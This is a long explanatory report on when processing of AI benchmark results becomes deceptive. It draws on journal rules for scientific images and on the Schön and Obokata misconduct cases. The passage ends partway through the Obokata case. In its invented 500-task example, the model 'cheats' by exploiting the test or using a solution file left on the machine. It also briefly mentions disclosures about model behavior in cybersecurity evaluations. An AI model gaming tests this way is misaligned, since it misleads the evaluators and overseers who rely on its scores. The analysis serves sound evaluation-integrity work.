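# Telling acceptable processing from deceptive alteration in AI evaluation reports

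## What an AI evaluation report contains and where it gets processed

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model or system, together with the reported score. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate new models before release and publish the results in launch announcements and in long technical documents called system cards. Government institutes, research groups and commercial testers also publish evaluations of these models. Many of these tests use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring method.

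Before publishing their results, evaluators drop faulty items, rerun failed attempts, choose which scores to show and sometimes correct the grades. Much of this processing is necessary, but some of it can mislead. NIST, the US standards agency, said in a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. Biology journals faced a similar problem with digital images and wrote rules that separate honest adjustment from manipulation. Those rules offer a starting point for AI evaluation.

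### Who relies on the results

Companies now routinely use external benchmark scores when choosing which models to buy, according to a survey of 100 chief information officers cited in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's slides and reorganizes a team around the model. In SWE-bench Verified, a model writes fixes for real bug reports and change requests from open-source projects, and each project's own tests grade them. The slides omit the fact that some of those tests check for requirements missing from the task description.

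Researchers and funders also use scores to guide their decisions. In 1987, the first speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defense research agency, showed AI doing no better than simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) lists that result as one cause of a long drop in funding.

Regulators use evaluations as evidence about risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the EU, refers evaluators to that requirement. Safety reviewers inside and outside AI companies also use test results.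 In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites outside testing by the research group METR. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Most of these readers see little beyond the final number. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the publisher left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no second measurement to check it against. When several organizations reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the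 time.

### An example with 500 tasks

This report will return to the following invented example. A developer has a model attempt 500 coding tasks, once each. The model passes 300 and fails 180. On the other 20, the test software crashes before the model gives any answer. A reviewer then reads the logs and flags ten of the passes as cheating, meaning that the model exploited the test or broke its rules instead of doing the task, for example by using a solution file that someone left on the test machine.

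| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Pass, not flagged | 290 |
| Pass, flagged as cheating | 10 |
| Failure | 180 |
| Crash before any answer | 20 |
| Total | 500 |

The raw score is 300 out of 500, or 60.0%. It already reflects two decisions, to count a crash as a failed task and to count a flagged pass as a pass. Another evaluator could decide both differently and get a different score from the same 500 attempts.

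### From the raw record to the published score

Before testing, the developer has to pick a variant, one of several versions of a model it has trained or configured. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, the numbers that training fixes in a model. Yet a table from R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 84.3 and Mythos 5 at 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of technical tasks done on a computer. The gap comes from a safety filter in Fable 5 that, when it is triggered, switches the task to an older model, Opus 4.8, partway through. Either number could be called the underlying model's score, but only 84.3 describes Fable 5 as customers get it.

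A model may not have attempted every item in the benchmark that a report names. Reuel and colleagues trace a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to accuracy on one part of a smaller set called MATH-500. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini, because of difficulties with its infrastructure.

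The harness is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, time limits and retry rules. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides it into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, and an agent harness (or scaffold), which lets the model use tools and work in steps. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and its scaffold together. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

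Sometimes the effect is far larger. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness.

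I would be wrong to call either harness the neutral one.

Whether to use the same setup for every model or customize it depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always keep scoring constant across models, but to let prompts and settings vary when they want to know the most a model can do. Trying to bring out that best performance is called elicitation. Epoch AI points out that customizing the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and encourages tuning to the test.

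The evaluators then start the runs. A run is one attempt by a model at an item, or at the whole benchmark where the text says so. Results vary between runs because models generate their outputs partly at random, and hardware also affects them. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers gave the same Claude model the same tasks and harness under six limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit to 0.5% with no limit, and the score rose by 6 percentage points. At first, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond about three times the recommended resources, it let the model solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out. The 20 crashes in the invented example affected 4% of tasks, which is within Anthropic's range, but readers can't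 tell from the crash count alone how many of those tasks the model could have passed.

The raw record contains the unaltered outputs, logs, settings and grades of every run, including discarded ones. Epoch AI keeps the prompt, response and score for each question in its own tests and lets readers browse them. A good record also includes the model version, the provider that served it, the version of the test code, and whether each run was for debugging or final.

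A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks each output as right or wrong. Each kind of grader makes different mistakes. Programs tend to reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The grader marked this as a failure, and someone then has to decide whether to keep that grade.

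Evaluators also have to decide which runs count. Epoch AI has handled failed requests in two ways. In an experiment comparing the companies that serve models, it retried each failed request up to three times and then scored the item as wrong, because unreliable service was part of what it wanted to measure. For its public results, it clears nearly all such errors before reporting a score. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI had to decide how to score tasks on which the model refused and an older model stepped in. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 score is 85.02% (227 of 267 tasks) if those tasks can count as passes and 79.03% (211 of 267) if they all count as failures.

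When a model attempts an item more than once, evaluators have to choose how to combine the results. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts, each with a 75% chance of passing. Its average score is 75%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which evaluators call pass@3, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. A programmer who can check several proposed solutions may care about the 98%, while a company offering the model to customers should probably look at the 42%.

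Most reports then compare the score with another model's result. Evaluators can test the other model themselves or copy a published figure. Anthropic took its competitors' figures for the Fable 5 system card from those competitors' own publications, according to Digital Applied (2026). Copied figures can come from different test conditions. Constantin notes that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed two harnesses, and only Sol's figure came from the standard one.

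In the last step, someone draws the chart and writes the caption. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. The company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and changed the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". These look like ordinary mistakes, though a wrong label can mislead a reader as much as a wrong score.

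### The four operations

An unprocessed score does not exist, because somebody has to grade the outputs, decide what counts and combine the results. A demand for "raw scores only" therefore cannot separate honest reports from deceptive ones. What can be judged is each processing step, meaning anything done between the raw record and the published result that can change what a reader sees. These steps fall into four operations:

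- Filtering removes items or runs from the count. The developer in the example might leave out the 20 crashes.
- Rerunning repeats attempts and settles which of them count. The developer might give the crashed tasks a second try.
- Selecting shows some results, model variants or examples and not others. The developer might have tested four variants and published the best.
- Post-processing changes outputs, grades or figures after the run. The developer might turn the ten flagged passes into failures.

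One act can combine several processing steps. A developer who runs the whole benchmark five times and publishes the highest score has both rerun the test and selected a result. Testing with three harnesses and reporting the results from only one is also selection, but choosing a harness before the test is not a processing step in this sense.

### Sampling error

The 60.0% would carry some uncertainty even if every one of these choices were beyond dispute. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar items. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. For items that a model either passes or fails, with a score $p$ on $n$ items, the formula gives

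$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 55.7% to 64.3%.

Comparisons between models are even less certain. If a second model scores about the same on a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2.2² + 2.2²), about 3.1 points, so a gap of up to 6 points could plausibly be due to chance. Evaluators can reduce this error by giving both models the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. The formula also assumes that items are independent. Miller found that when several questions concern the same passage of text, the correct standard error could be three times the simple one. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for these calculations, notes that evaluators have mostly published scores without error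 bars.

Sampling error shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but a change in the score caused by processing does not. The ten flagged passes are worth 2.0 points, slightly less than one standard error, so nobody could detect them from the score alone. With 50,000 tasks and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points, but the flagged passes would still be worth 2.0. A report that gives an error bar therefore still needs to describe the processing.

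### Why scientific images are a useful comparison

A microscope camera records a grid of light intensities, often over a wider range than a screen or printed page can show. Before anyone can read the image, a biologist has to decide which intensities appear black and which white, what color to give each fluorescent dye, and where to crop. Readers still treat the published picture as a record of what was in the sample, and in many papers it is the main evidence for the claim. Evaluation scores are similar. Nobody can take in the logs of 500 coding runs until someone grades the runs and averages the results, but a buyer who sees 60.0% treats it as a record of what the model did. In both fields, the person making the adjustments often has a stake in the result, and the reader usually sees only the adjusted version. Journal editors could not ban adjustment, so they had to work out which adjustments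 keep the record truthful.

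## The rules journals apply to scientific images

The most influential rules come from the *Journal of Cell Biology* (JCB), whose editors were thinking mainly of gel blots and micrographs.

To make a blot, a biologist loads protein samples side by side into a slab of gel and runs an electric current through it. Each sample travels down its own lane, and small proteins travel farther than large ones. The biologist then transfers the proteins to a membrane and washes a labeled antibody over it. The antibody sticks to one protein and marks its position as a band. The darker the band, the more of that protein the sample contains. Many blots include a loading control, a band for a protein that every sample should contain in equal amounts. Readers use it to check that each lane received the same quantity of material.

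A micrograph is a photograph taken through a microscope. It shows one field, the part of the slide in view. Readers use it to judge, for example, where a protein is in a cell.

The JCB began taking manuscripts electronically in December 2001. Mike Rossner, then its managing editor, explained in *Figure manipulation* (2002) that many reviewers printed the files, and that the printouts hid alterations visible on a screen. The journal therefore began checking the images in every accepted paper. In 2004 Rossner and the cell biologist Kenneth Yamada published a fuller account of the rules, illustrated with doctored images they had made to imitate real cases. *Restrictions on Image Manipulation* (2019), a guide from Japan's medical research funding agency, AMED, calls their article a landmark.

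### The rules and their examples

Authors may not enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature within an image. Rossner and Yamada's first example is a blot with one band deleted. The deletion breaks the rule even if the author believes the band was irrelevant background, because the author could be wrong and another scientist might have recognized the band as real and important. Adding a band is just as bad. In the second example, someone has copied the band in lane 2 into lane 3. Even if the author loaded the wrong sample and knows that the right one contains the protein, the image shows a result that the experiment did not produce.

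The same rule covers much smaller changes. An author may not lighten a single band to make a series look more regular, or use Photoshop's "Rubber Stamp" tool to paint clean background over a smudge. In one example, an author darkened the gold particles that mark a protein's position in an electron micrograph. Although the particles were real, Rossner and Yamada call this misconduct, because arrows or disclosed false color would have drawn attention to them without changing the data. The rule exists so that readers can see something the author overlooked or dismissed.

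Authors may adjust brightness and contrast across the whole image, provided that no information disappears. Rossner and Yamada show one blot at three levels of contrast. The change from the first to the second is acceptable because every band stays visible, but the change to the third is unacceptable because several bands vanish. Any scan of a blot has some gray background, so a perfectly clean background should make reviewers suspect that faint bands have vanished too. Rossner and Yamada also warn against changing the contrast of an experimental image but not of the control image beside it.

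The rule needs both conditions, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a camera records two glowing cells at brightness 50 and 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 gives 75 and 150, so the second cell is still twice as bright as the first. Subtracting 60 from every pixel gives 0 and 40. This adjustment also applies to the whole image, but it erases the first cell.

Nonlinear changes need disclosure in the figure legend. The main example is gamma correction, which raises each pixel's brightness to a power:

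$$\text{new} = 255 \times \left(\frac{\text{old}}{255}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.5, the two cells become about 113 and 160. The second is only 1.4 times as bright as the first, so a reader who judges amounts by eye would underestimate the difference. Rossner and Yamada do not forbid such changes, because they are sometimes the only way to make an important feature visible. Readers can allow for the distortion if the change is disclosed.

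Authors who join pieces of different images must mark the joins. An author may cut a whole lane out of a blot and close the gap, but has to leave a thin line where the pieces meet and explain it in the legend. In his 2002 editorial, Rossner had accepted rearranged lanes without mentioning a line. For micrographs, the 2004 article shows a picture combining cells from several microscope fields without any visible border. Raising the contrast reveals the edges of the inserted pieces. Every cell in the picture may be genuine, but readers assume that one micrograph shows one field, so without marked joins they would conclude that these cells lay near each other on the slide.

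A line between pieces of different gels isn't enough if the author wants to compare amounts of a protein. Rossner and Yamada consider such comparisons unacceptable and tell authors to rerun all the samples on the same gel. How dark a band looks depends on the amount of protein, but also on the exposure and the antibody, which can differ between gels. AMED gives a similar example with micrographs, in which a scientist stains a normal protein with one antibody and a mutant protein with another. The first image cannot serve as the control for the second, even if a properly matched control would have looked almost the same.

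Finally, authors must keep the original data exactly as the instrument recorded them, along with the instrument settings, so that they or anyone else can check whether an adjustment lost information. According to the Council of Science Editors' *Digital Images and Misconduct*, a white paper section that Rossner took the lead in writing, a journal may revoke its acceptance of a paper if the authors cannot produce the originals. Rossner has since argued for a strict definition of an original. For a blot, it would be the X-ray film itself or the scan of the complete blot in the format in which it was first saved, not a cropped copy.

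### Violations that leave the conclusion intact

An author can break these rules and still be right about the biology. Lightening a single band may not alter the overall interpretation, but Rossner and Yamada consider it misconduct anyway. Nature (2005) reported that Motoshi Sawada, a postdoctoral researcher, had moved a band on one blot and reused bands from another in two figures of a paper on cell death. He and the head of the laboratory, Shigemi Matsuyama, returned to the original data and produced corrected figures, which confirmed the paper's conclusions. The first version still misrepresented the blots, and readers could not have known that the conclusions held until they saw the originals.

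The rules also distinguish degrees of severity. Rossner and Yamada consider creating a result worse than making weak data look better. The Council of Science Editors' white paper turns this distinction into two categories. "Inappropriate" manipulation breaks the guidelines without affecting the interpretation of the data, and the author has to remake the figure. "Fraudulent" manipulation does affect the interpretation, as when someone deletes a band to hide that a negative control failed. Four JCB editors must agree that manipulation is fraudulent before the journal revokes a paper's acceptance. The word "fraudulent" is a little misleading, since the category depends on the effect of the change. The Biologist's *Focus on*, a briefing on image manipulation, notes that the JCB does not investigate intent.

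Before Photoshop, a scientist could take several exposures of the same blot and publish the one that looked best. Rossner and Yamada concede that their rules may be stricter than the old practice, but they say that anyone who would once have repeated the work to get a presentable image should probably still repeat it. That is a good argument against touching up images to save time, but it doesn't show that touching up a smudge is always misconduct. Later classifications have mostly treated such cases as matters for correction.

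### What the rules leave out

Rossner and Yamada wrote detailed rules only for changes made to existing images. They also condemned three other ways to mislead: choosing microscope settings that keep an unwelcome signal from reaching the camera, presenting a very unusual result as typical, and hiding negative results that contradict the conclusion. In all three cases, the published image could match its original pixel for pixel, so comparing the two would not reveal the deception.

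Later guidance from AMED addresses part of this problem. In one example, the amount of a protein varies from cell to cell, and the author crops the picture to show only cells without the protein. AMED classes this as falsification, the term in misconduct rules for changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. A reviewer can detect the cropping by asking for the uncropped image, but the selection would be much harder to detect if the scientist had photographed only cells without the protein.

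### What screening found

The best source for the JCB's screening statistics is Rossner's own account in The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *Mike Rossner* (2013), which covers nearly 11 years. At least 25% of accepted manuscripts needed at least one figure remade because of manipulation that broke the guidelines but did not affect the interpretation of the data. The journal revoked its acceptance of 1% because manipulation had affected the interpretation of at least one piece of data. Both percentages barely changed over the period.

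Secondary sources often garble these numbers. The Biologist changes "at least 25%" to "up to 25%" and credits the 1% to the 2004 article, which contains no such figure. In United Press International's *Now you see it; now you think you see it* (2006), the journal's editor, Ira Mellman, says authors had engaged in fraud in "1 percent of the cases". If "cases" meant papers with a manipulated figure, the rate would be only 2 or 3 per 1,000 accepted papers. Rossner's 1% is also not the share of papers with false main conclusions, because a paper counted if even one piece of data was affected.

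Other counts from the same journal don't match perfectly. According to Nature, Rossner estimated roughly 20% in 2005. The Chronicle of Higher Education (2008) reported 250 papers with questionable figures, of which the journal had rejected 25, or one in ten. Rossner's percentages imply about one in 25. The newspaper may have used a narrower definition of "questionable".

Rossner could not say how many manipulated images the screeners had missed, so the figures are minimums. They also come from one journal. Jana Christopher, an image analyst who has screened manuscripts for several journals, gives wider ranges in *Jana Christopher*, an interview with the UK Research Integrity Office. Depending on the journal, Christopher flagged 20% to 35% of accepted manuscripts for image problems, and editors withdrew acceptance of 1% to 8%.

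Nature reported that in the vast majority of the JCB's cases, the authors did not know they had broken the rules and could supply acceptable images. But according to Rossner, universal screening did not seem to deter anyone. In *Hwang case review committee misses the mark* (2007), he called adopting the rules without checking that papers complied a fraud on the community, because readers would assume that the papers had met the standard.

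### The 2016 survey of published papers

In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) looked for one fault, the use of the same image or part of an image to represent different experiments. Bik examined by eye 20,621 papers containing the term "Western blot", published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Casadevall and Fang then independently reviewed each suspected duplication. A paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for 90.4% of the papers Bik had flagged.

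They found inappropriate duplications in 782 papers, or 3.8%, and sorted these by the most serious problem in each:

| Type of duplication | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|
| Same image used twice | 230 | 29.4% |
| Image shifted, rotated or reversed | 356 | 45.5% |
| Image altered, for example with copied bands | 196 | 25.1% |

An author can easily insert the same file twice by accident. Rotating or altering an image takes some effort, so Bik and colleagues considered misconduct somewhat more likely in those cases, though they could not establish anyone's intent. Problems also tended to recur. The researchers took 559 flagged papers, checked 2,425 other papers by their first and last authors, and found duplications in 11.1% of them, almost three times the original rate.

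The 3.8% is consistent with Rossner's 25%. Bik and colleagues excluded unmarked splices and cleaned-up backgrounds, both of which break the JCB rules, and they studied papers after publication. They may also have missed some duplications, and they did not look for images reused across papers.

The share of papers with duplications ranged from 0.3% in the JCB to 12.4% in the *International Journal of Oncology*. Bik and colleagues took the JCB's low figure as a sign that its screening worked. That seems plausible, since the screeners removed such images before publication, but the comparison wasn't controlled, and journals also differ in how many figures they print and how carefully their authors prepare them.

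More recent surveys have found much higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (2025) puts the rate at 40% in animal research on one type of stroke, and lists earlier results of 6.1% for *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 16% for *Toxicology Reports* and 19% for preclinical studies of depression. These samples are narrow and the methods differ, so none of them gives a rate for biology as a whole.

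Image problems often don't lead to retraction. *Analysis and correction of inappropriate image duplication* reports that 59 duplications at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* led to 41 corrections, 5 retractions and 13 decisions to take no action. It attributes most such duplications to errors in preparing figures.

### Levels of severity

For years each publisher decided for itself how to respond to a bad image. In December 2021 a working group of STM, the international association of scientific publishers, released common recommendations with three levels of severity. Pesquisa FAPESP's *War on Photoshop* summarized the draft from that September:

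| Level | What it covers | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duplications or slight changes that do not influence the conclusions | Accept a corrected figure if the authors show good faith | Publish a correction |
| 2 | Significant changes to critical features, such as moving bands on a blot | Notify the institution; accept a corrected figure if the authors show it was a mistake | Retract, or retract and republish, if the change has no justification |
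| 3 | Several altered images with evident intent to mislead | Reject unless the authors have an excellent explanation; notify the institution | Publish an expression of concern |

*Publishers Tackle Doctoring of Research Images* (2021), Infosecurity Magazine's account of the draft, lists selective cropping or reporting among the examples of level 3 if the images no longer represent the original data. This detail is relevant to the gap left in 2004.

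The levels depend on the type and severity of the problem, whether it was an error or intentional, and its effect on the main conclusions. Members of the working group discussed these criteria in Science Editor's *Recommendations for Handling Image Integrity Issues* (2022), where Sowmya Swaminathan of Springer Nature said that the important question is whether the article's claim stands, and that intent does not finally decide the outcome. Many level 1 faults in one paper can also justify a stronger response, because together they undermine confidence in the findings.

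Rossner objected to the draft. In *Comments on STM "Recommendations for handling image integrity issues"* (2021), he argued that intent matters to a university deciding on misconduct, but not to an editor deciding whether to publish or correct a paper. He proposed a series of questions instead:

1. Is there reason to suspect manipulation? If so, the editor requests the source data.
2. Do the authors have the data?
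3. Does the figure represent the data accurately?
4. If not, does the manipulation affect how a reader would interpret the data?

The editor chooses between remedies only after that. Rossner also disagreed with letting editors ignore minor problems that don't change the main conclusions, because a reader may rely on the affected data.

Rossner's order of work seems better for an investigation, since an editor can't assign a level before seeing the originals. The levels are more useful afterward, for treating similar cases alike, but editors still have to use judgment. In STM's draft, using one image for two experiments can be a level 1 problem. A similar three-level table from the University of Iowa (2024) puts the reuse of control panels at level II, where the journal opens a formal investigation.

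### AI-altered images and screening software

The old rules remain the basis of current policy. Elsevier's *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation* repeats the JCB's ban on changing specific features almost word for word and refers editors to STM's levels. Some journals have explicitly extended their rules to AI. *Image integrity & digital figures*, the policy of Iran University of Medical Sciences' journals, requires all images, including those generated with AI-assisted tools, to represent the underlying data faithfully. A picture generated from a text prompt has no underlying data, so under that requirement it could illustrate an idea but not serve as evidence.

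These rules are harder to apply to AI restoration, which uses a trained model to remove noise from a micrograph or sharpen it. Rossner and Yamada accepted filters applied to a whole image if the author reported the details and the reasons. But a trained model can fill in what similar images usually contain, so it may add a feature in one spot even when the author applies it to the whole image. The closest precedent in the 2004 article is its advice not to give an image more pixels than the camera recorded, because the computer has to invent the extra data. By the same reasoning, an author who uses AI restoration should at least name the program and keep the unrestored image available.

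STM expects generative AI to make fabrication much easier and very difficult to detect, according to its *Image Integrity* page. One response is to prove where an image came from instead of searching it for signs of tampering. The STM-funded report *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research* (Jones, 2024) examines digital signatures backed by a central database of certified instruments. A signature made when a microscope records an image would let a publisher check whether anyone had changed the file since.

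Publishers have been automating the search for duplicated images, partly because of the volume of papers. Researchers published 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2024, up from 3.9 million five years earlier (STM, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology adopted the screening program Imagetwin (*ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, 2025). Journal Metrics, a blog, reports that the society's 12-month pilot covered 2,627 accepted manuscripts and flagged 3.9% of them. It also reports that the publishers of *Science* and the large open-access publisher MDPI have chosen a rival program, Proofig.

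Elsevier tells its editors that a person must review what these programs flag and discount the false positives. Christopher told the Council of Science Editors in 2022 that automated tools were good at finding duplications but worse at detecting manipulation. The tools have probably improved since then, but a search for duplicates will not find a deleted band or a faint signal lost to excessive contrast. An editor still needs the original image to find those.

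## What misconduct cases add: records, intent and honest error

A journal editor needs to know whether a figure misrepresents the data. An institution investigating the author also has to decide what the author knew and whether the fault was misconduct or a mistake. In an 1830 book on the state of English science, the mathematician Charles Babbage distinguished two ways of abusing genuine observations, which he called trimming and cooking.

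A trimmer subtracts a little from the observations furthest above the average and adds it to those furthest below. Suppose five measurements are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Moving one unit from the 12 to the 8 leaves the average at 10, but the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, falls from about 1.6 to 1.0. The measurements now look more precise than they were. A cook makes many observations and keeps only those that agree. With the same five measurements, a cook who hopes for 11 can keep 10, 11 and 12, which average 11.

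Babbage thought cooking did more harm than trimming because trimming doesn't change the average. That is true, but trimming also narrows the spread, which a reader needs to judge whether two results really differ. Babbage also recognized that selection can be innocent. An astronomer might use only the star catalogue that makes the results agree, either because the others are known to be inaccurate or because the astronomer has never heard of them.

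### The US definition of falsification

US rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, cover both of Babbage's abuses (42 CFR Part 93). The government published the current version in the Federal Register as *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), and institutions had to comply from January 1, 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations*.

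Falsification means "manipulating research materials, equipment, or processes", or "changing or omitting data or results", so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. Trimming changes data and cooking omits them. Fabrication, a separate offense, means making up data or results and recording or reporting them.

A false record is not enough for a finding of misconduct. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for findings of research misconduct* (2024) sets three conditions, and all of them must hold:

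- The conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence proves the allegation.

Under the 2024 revision, acting intentionally means aiming to carry out the act, acting knowingly means being aware of it, and acting recklessly means being indifferent to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Neither "intentionally" nor "knowingly" requires a wish to deceive anyone. A scientist who deletes a band to hide a failed control acts intentionally. One who fills a figure from a folder of unlabeled images, aware that some come from other experiments, is at least reckless.

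Preponderance is a fairly low standard of proof, far lower than the one criminal courts use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preponderance of the evidence* (2024) defines it as evidence showing that the fact at issue is more likely true than not.

Part 93 excludes honest error and differences of opinion from misconduct. If two statisticians disagree about whether to discard an outlier, neither has falsified anything by following a defensible method and reporting it. The government's draft rule in the Federal Register defined honest error, but the final rule does not. The institution has to prove misconduct, and it must consider any credible evidence of honest error that the accused presents.

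Under the 2024 text, missing records are evidence of misconduct if the accused intentionally or knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegations, or claims to have them but refuses to hand them over. Losing data through carelessness years before the allegations does not meet either condition.

### Jan Hendrik Schön: repeated curves and deleted data

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a series of breakthroughs in superconductivity and molecular electronics around 2000. His managers heard of problems with the work in autumn 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, according to Physics Today's *Investigation finds that one Lucent physicist engaged in scientific misconduct*. *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002) reports that, the following spring, other physicists noticed similar graphs in two papers in *Science* and one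 in *Nature*. Bell Labs then asked five scientists, four of them from outside the company, to investigate.

Similar graphs were suspicious because real measurements contain random noise, which differs between experiments even when the curves have the same shape. Suppose two curves have 20 points each, with independent, normally distributed noise of the same typical size. The chance that the noise at one pair of points agrees to within a tenth of that size is about 5.6%. The chance that it agrees this closely at all 20 pairs is 0.056²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁵.

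In *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002) examined 24 allegations drawn from complaints about 25 papers. They sorted the allegations into three classes: data from one experiment substituted into another, data more precise than a real experiment could yield, and results that contradicted known physics.

The committee wanted to see the original measurements, but Schön had deleted almost all of them. He reportedly said that his old computer lacked the memory to keep them. He had also kept no systematic laboratory records, and no working devices remained for repeating the measurements. Some had broken during testing or in transit, and he had thrown others away. No coauthor had witnessed any of the most important results.

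Electronic drafts of the papers survived, with the processed numbers behind each graph still embedded in them, so the committee could compare curves point by point. The comparisons showed that Schön had used the same data for different materials and devices. He had not always done so in the same way, and the committee did not treat every case alike.

Sometimes Schön had substituted a whole data set. He accepted that the data were wrong in many of these cases and said that he could have made honest mistakes. Attaching the wrong file once could be an accident, but because the substitutions were repeated, the committee concluded that he had at least shown "reckless disregard for the sanctity of data".

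In other figures, Schön reused whole curves or parts of them and plotted mathematical functions as if they were measurements. Picking the wrong file could not explain this. He admitted many of these cases but said he had wanted a more convincing picture of behavior he had really observed. The committee called this misconduct. In a figure on superconductivity in the plastic polythiophene, identical curves appeared several times, in whole or in part. Schön agreed that these data were invalid and could not explain where they came from.

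Beasley and colleagues found misconduct by Schön in 16 of the 24 allegations, and Bell Labs fired him. Of the other eight allegations, two had no clear connection to a publication, and six were "troubling" but lacked compelling evidence. The committee cleared every coauthor of misconduct but left open whether one had met the responsibilities of a coauthor.

The repeated curves, not the deleted files, proved that Schön had falsified data. But deleting the files removed the only evidence that could have supported his account.

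### Haruko Obokata: a lane from another gel

In January 2014, Haruko Obokata of RIKEN, a Japanese national research institute, and her colleagues published two papers in *Nature* reporting that a brief bath in acid turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. They called the process STAP, for stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency. Bloggers soon found problems in the figures, and RIKEN began investigating six of these problems.

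One concerned a gel meant to show that the team's stem cells came from mature cells and not from a few stem cells already in the sample. T cells, a type of white blood cell, cut out part of one gene as they mature, which leaves a shorter piece of DNA. If the new stem cells carried the shortened piece, they must have come from mature T cells. The gel displayed DNA from the new cells next to a positive control, a lane of DNA known to contain the shortened piece, so that readers could see where the short band should appear.

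Obokata had taken the control lane from another gel, where the band was clearer, and laid it over the original lane, with no line to mark the join. The size markers, DNA fragments of known length, had traveled about 1.6 times as far on the other gel, so she stretched the original image to fit.

She defended this in her appeal, arguing that falsification means creating the appearance of a good result where none exists. She said that her gel and its result were genuine, and that a clearer control did not change the result. She argued that adjusting the contrast could not affect it either, because the image showed only whether the shortened DNA was present, not how much there was. She also maintained that the size markers on the two gels lined up.

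Watanabe, Iwama and colleagues (2014), in *Report on the Results of the Review of the Appeal*, rejected every part of this. RIKEN's rules define falsification as manipulation that makes research results no longer genuine. The committee took "results" to mean the published figure, not the conclusion Obokata drew from it. Inventing a result from nothing would be a typical case of misconduct, but a figure can also be false when good data exist.

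They then showed that the splice had hidden a mismatch between the two gels. The short band should contain about 180 base pairs of DNA. Calculated from each gel's own markers, its size was 262.0 base pairs on the first gel and 284.8 on the second, a difference of about 8%. Other bands in the lane differed by less than 1%. Obokata could not have lined up both the markers and the short bands, and the published figure lined up the bands. She first told the committee that she had verified the alignment, but later said that she had checked it only by eye.

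The committee also cited the mismatch in response to her point about contrast. A control band helps readers identify another band only if the control band's size is known. Because the splice had separated the control band from its own size markers, readers could no longer use that lane to identify another band, even to answer a yes-or-no question.

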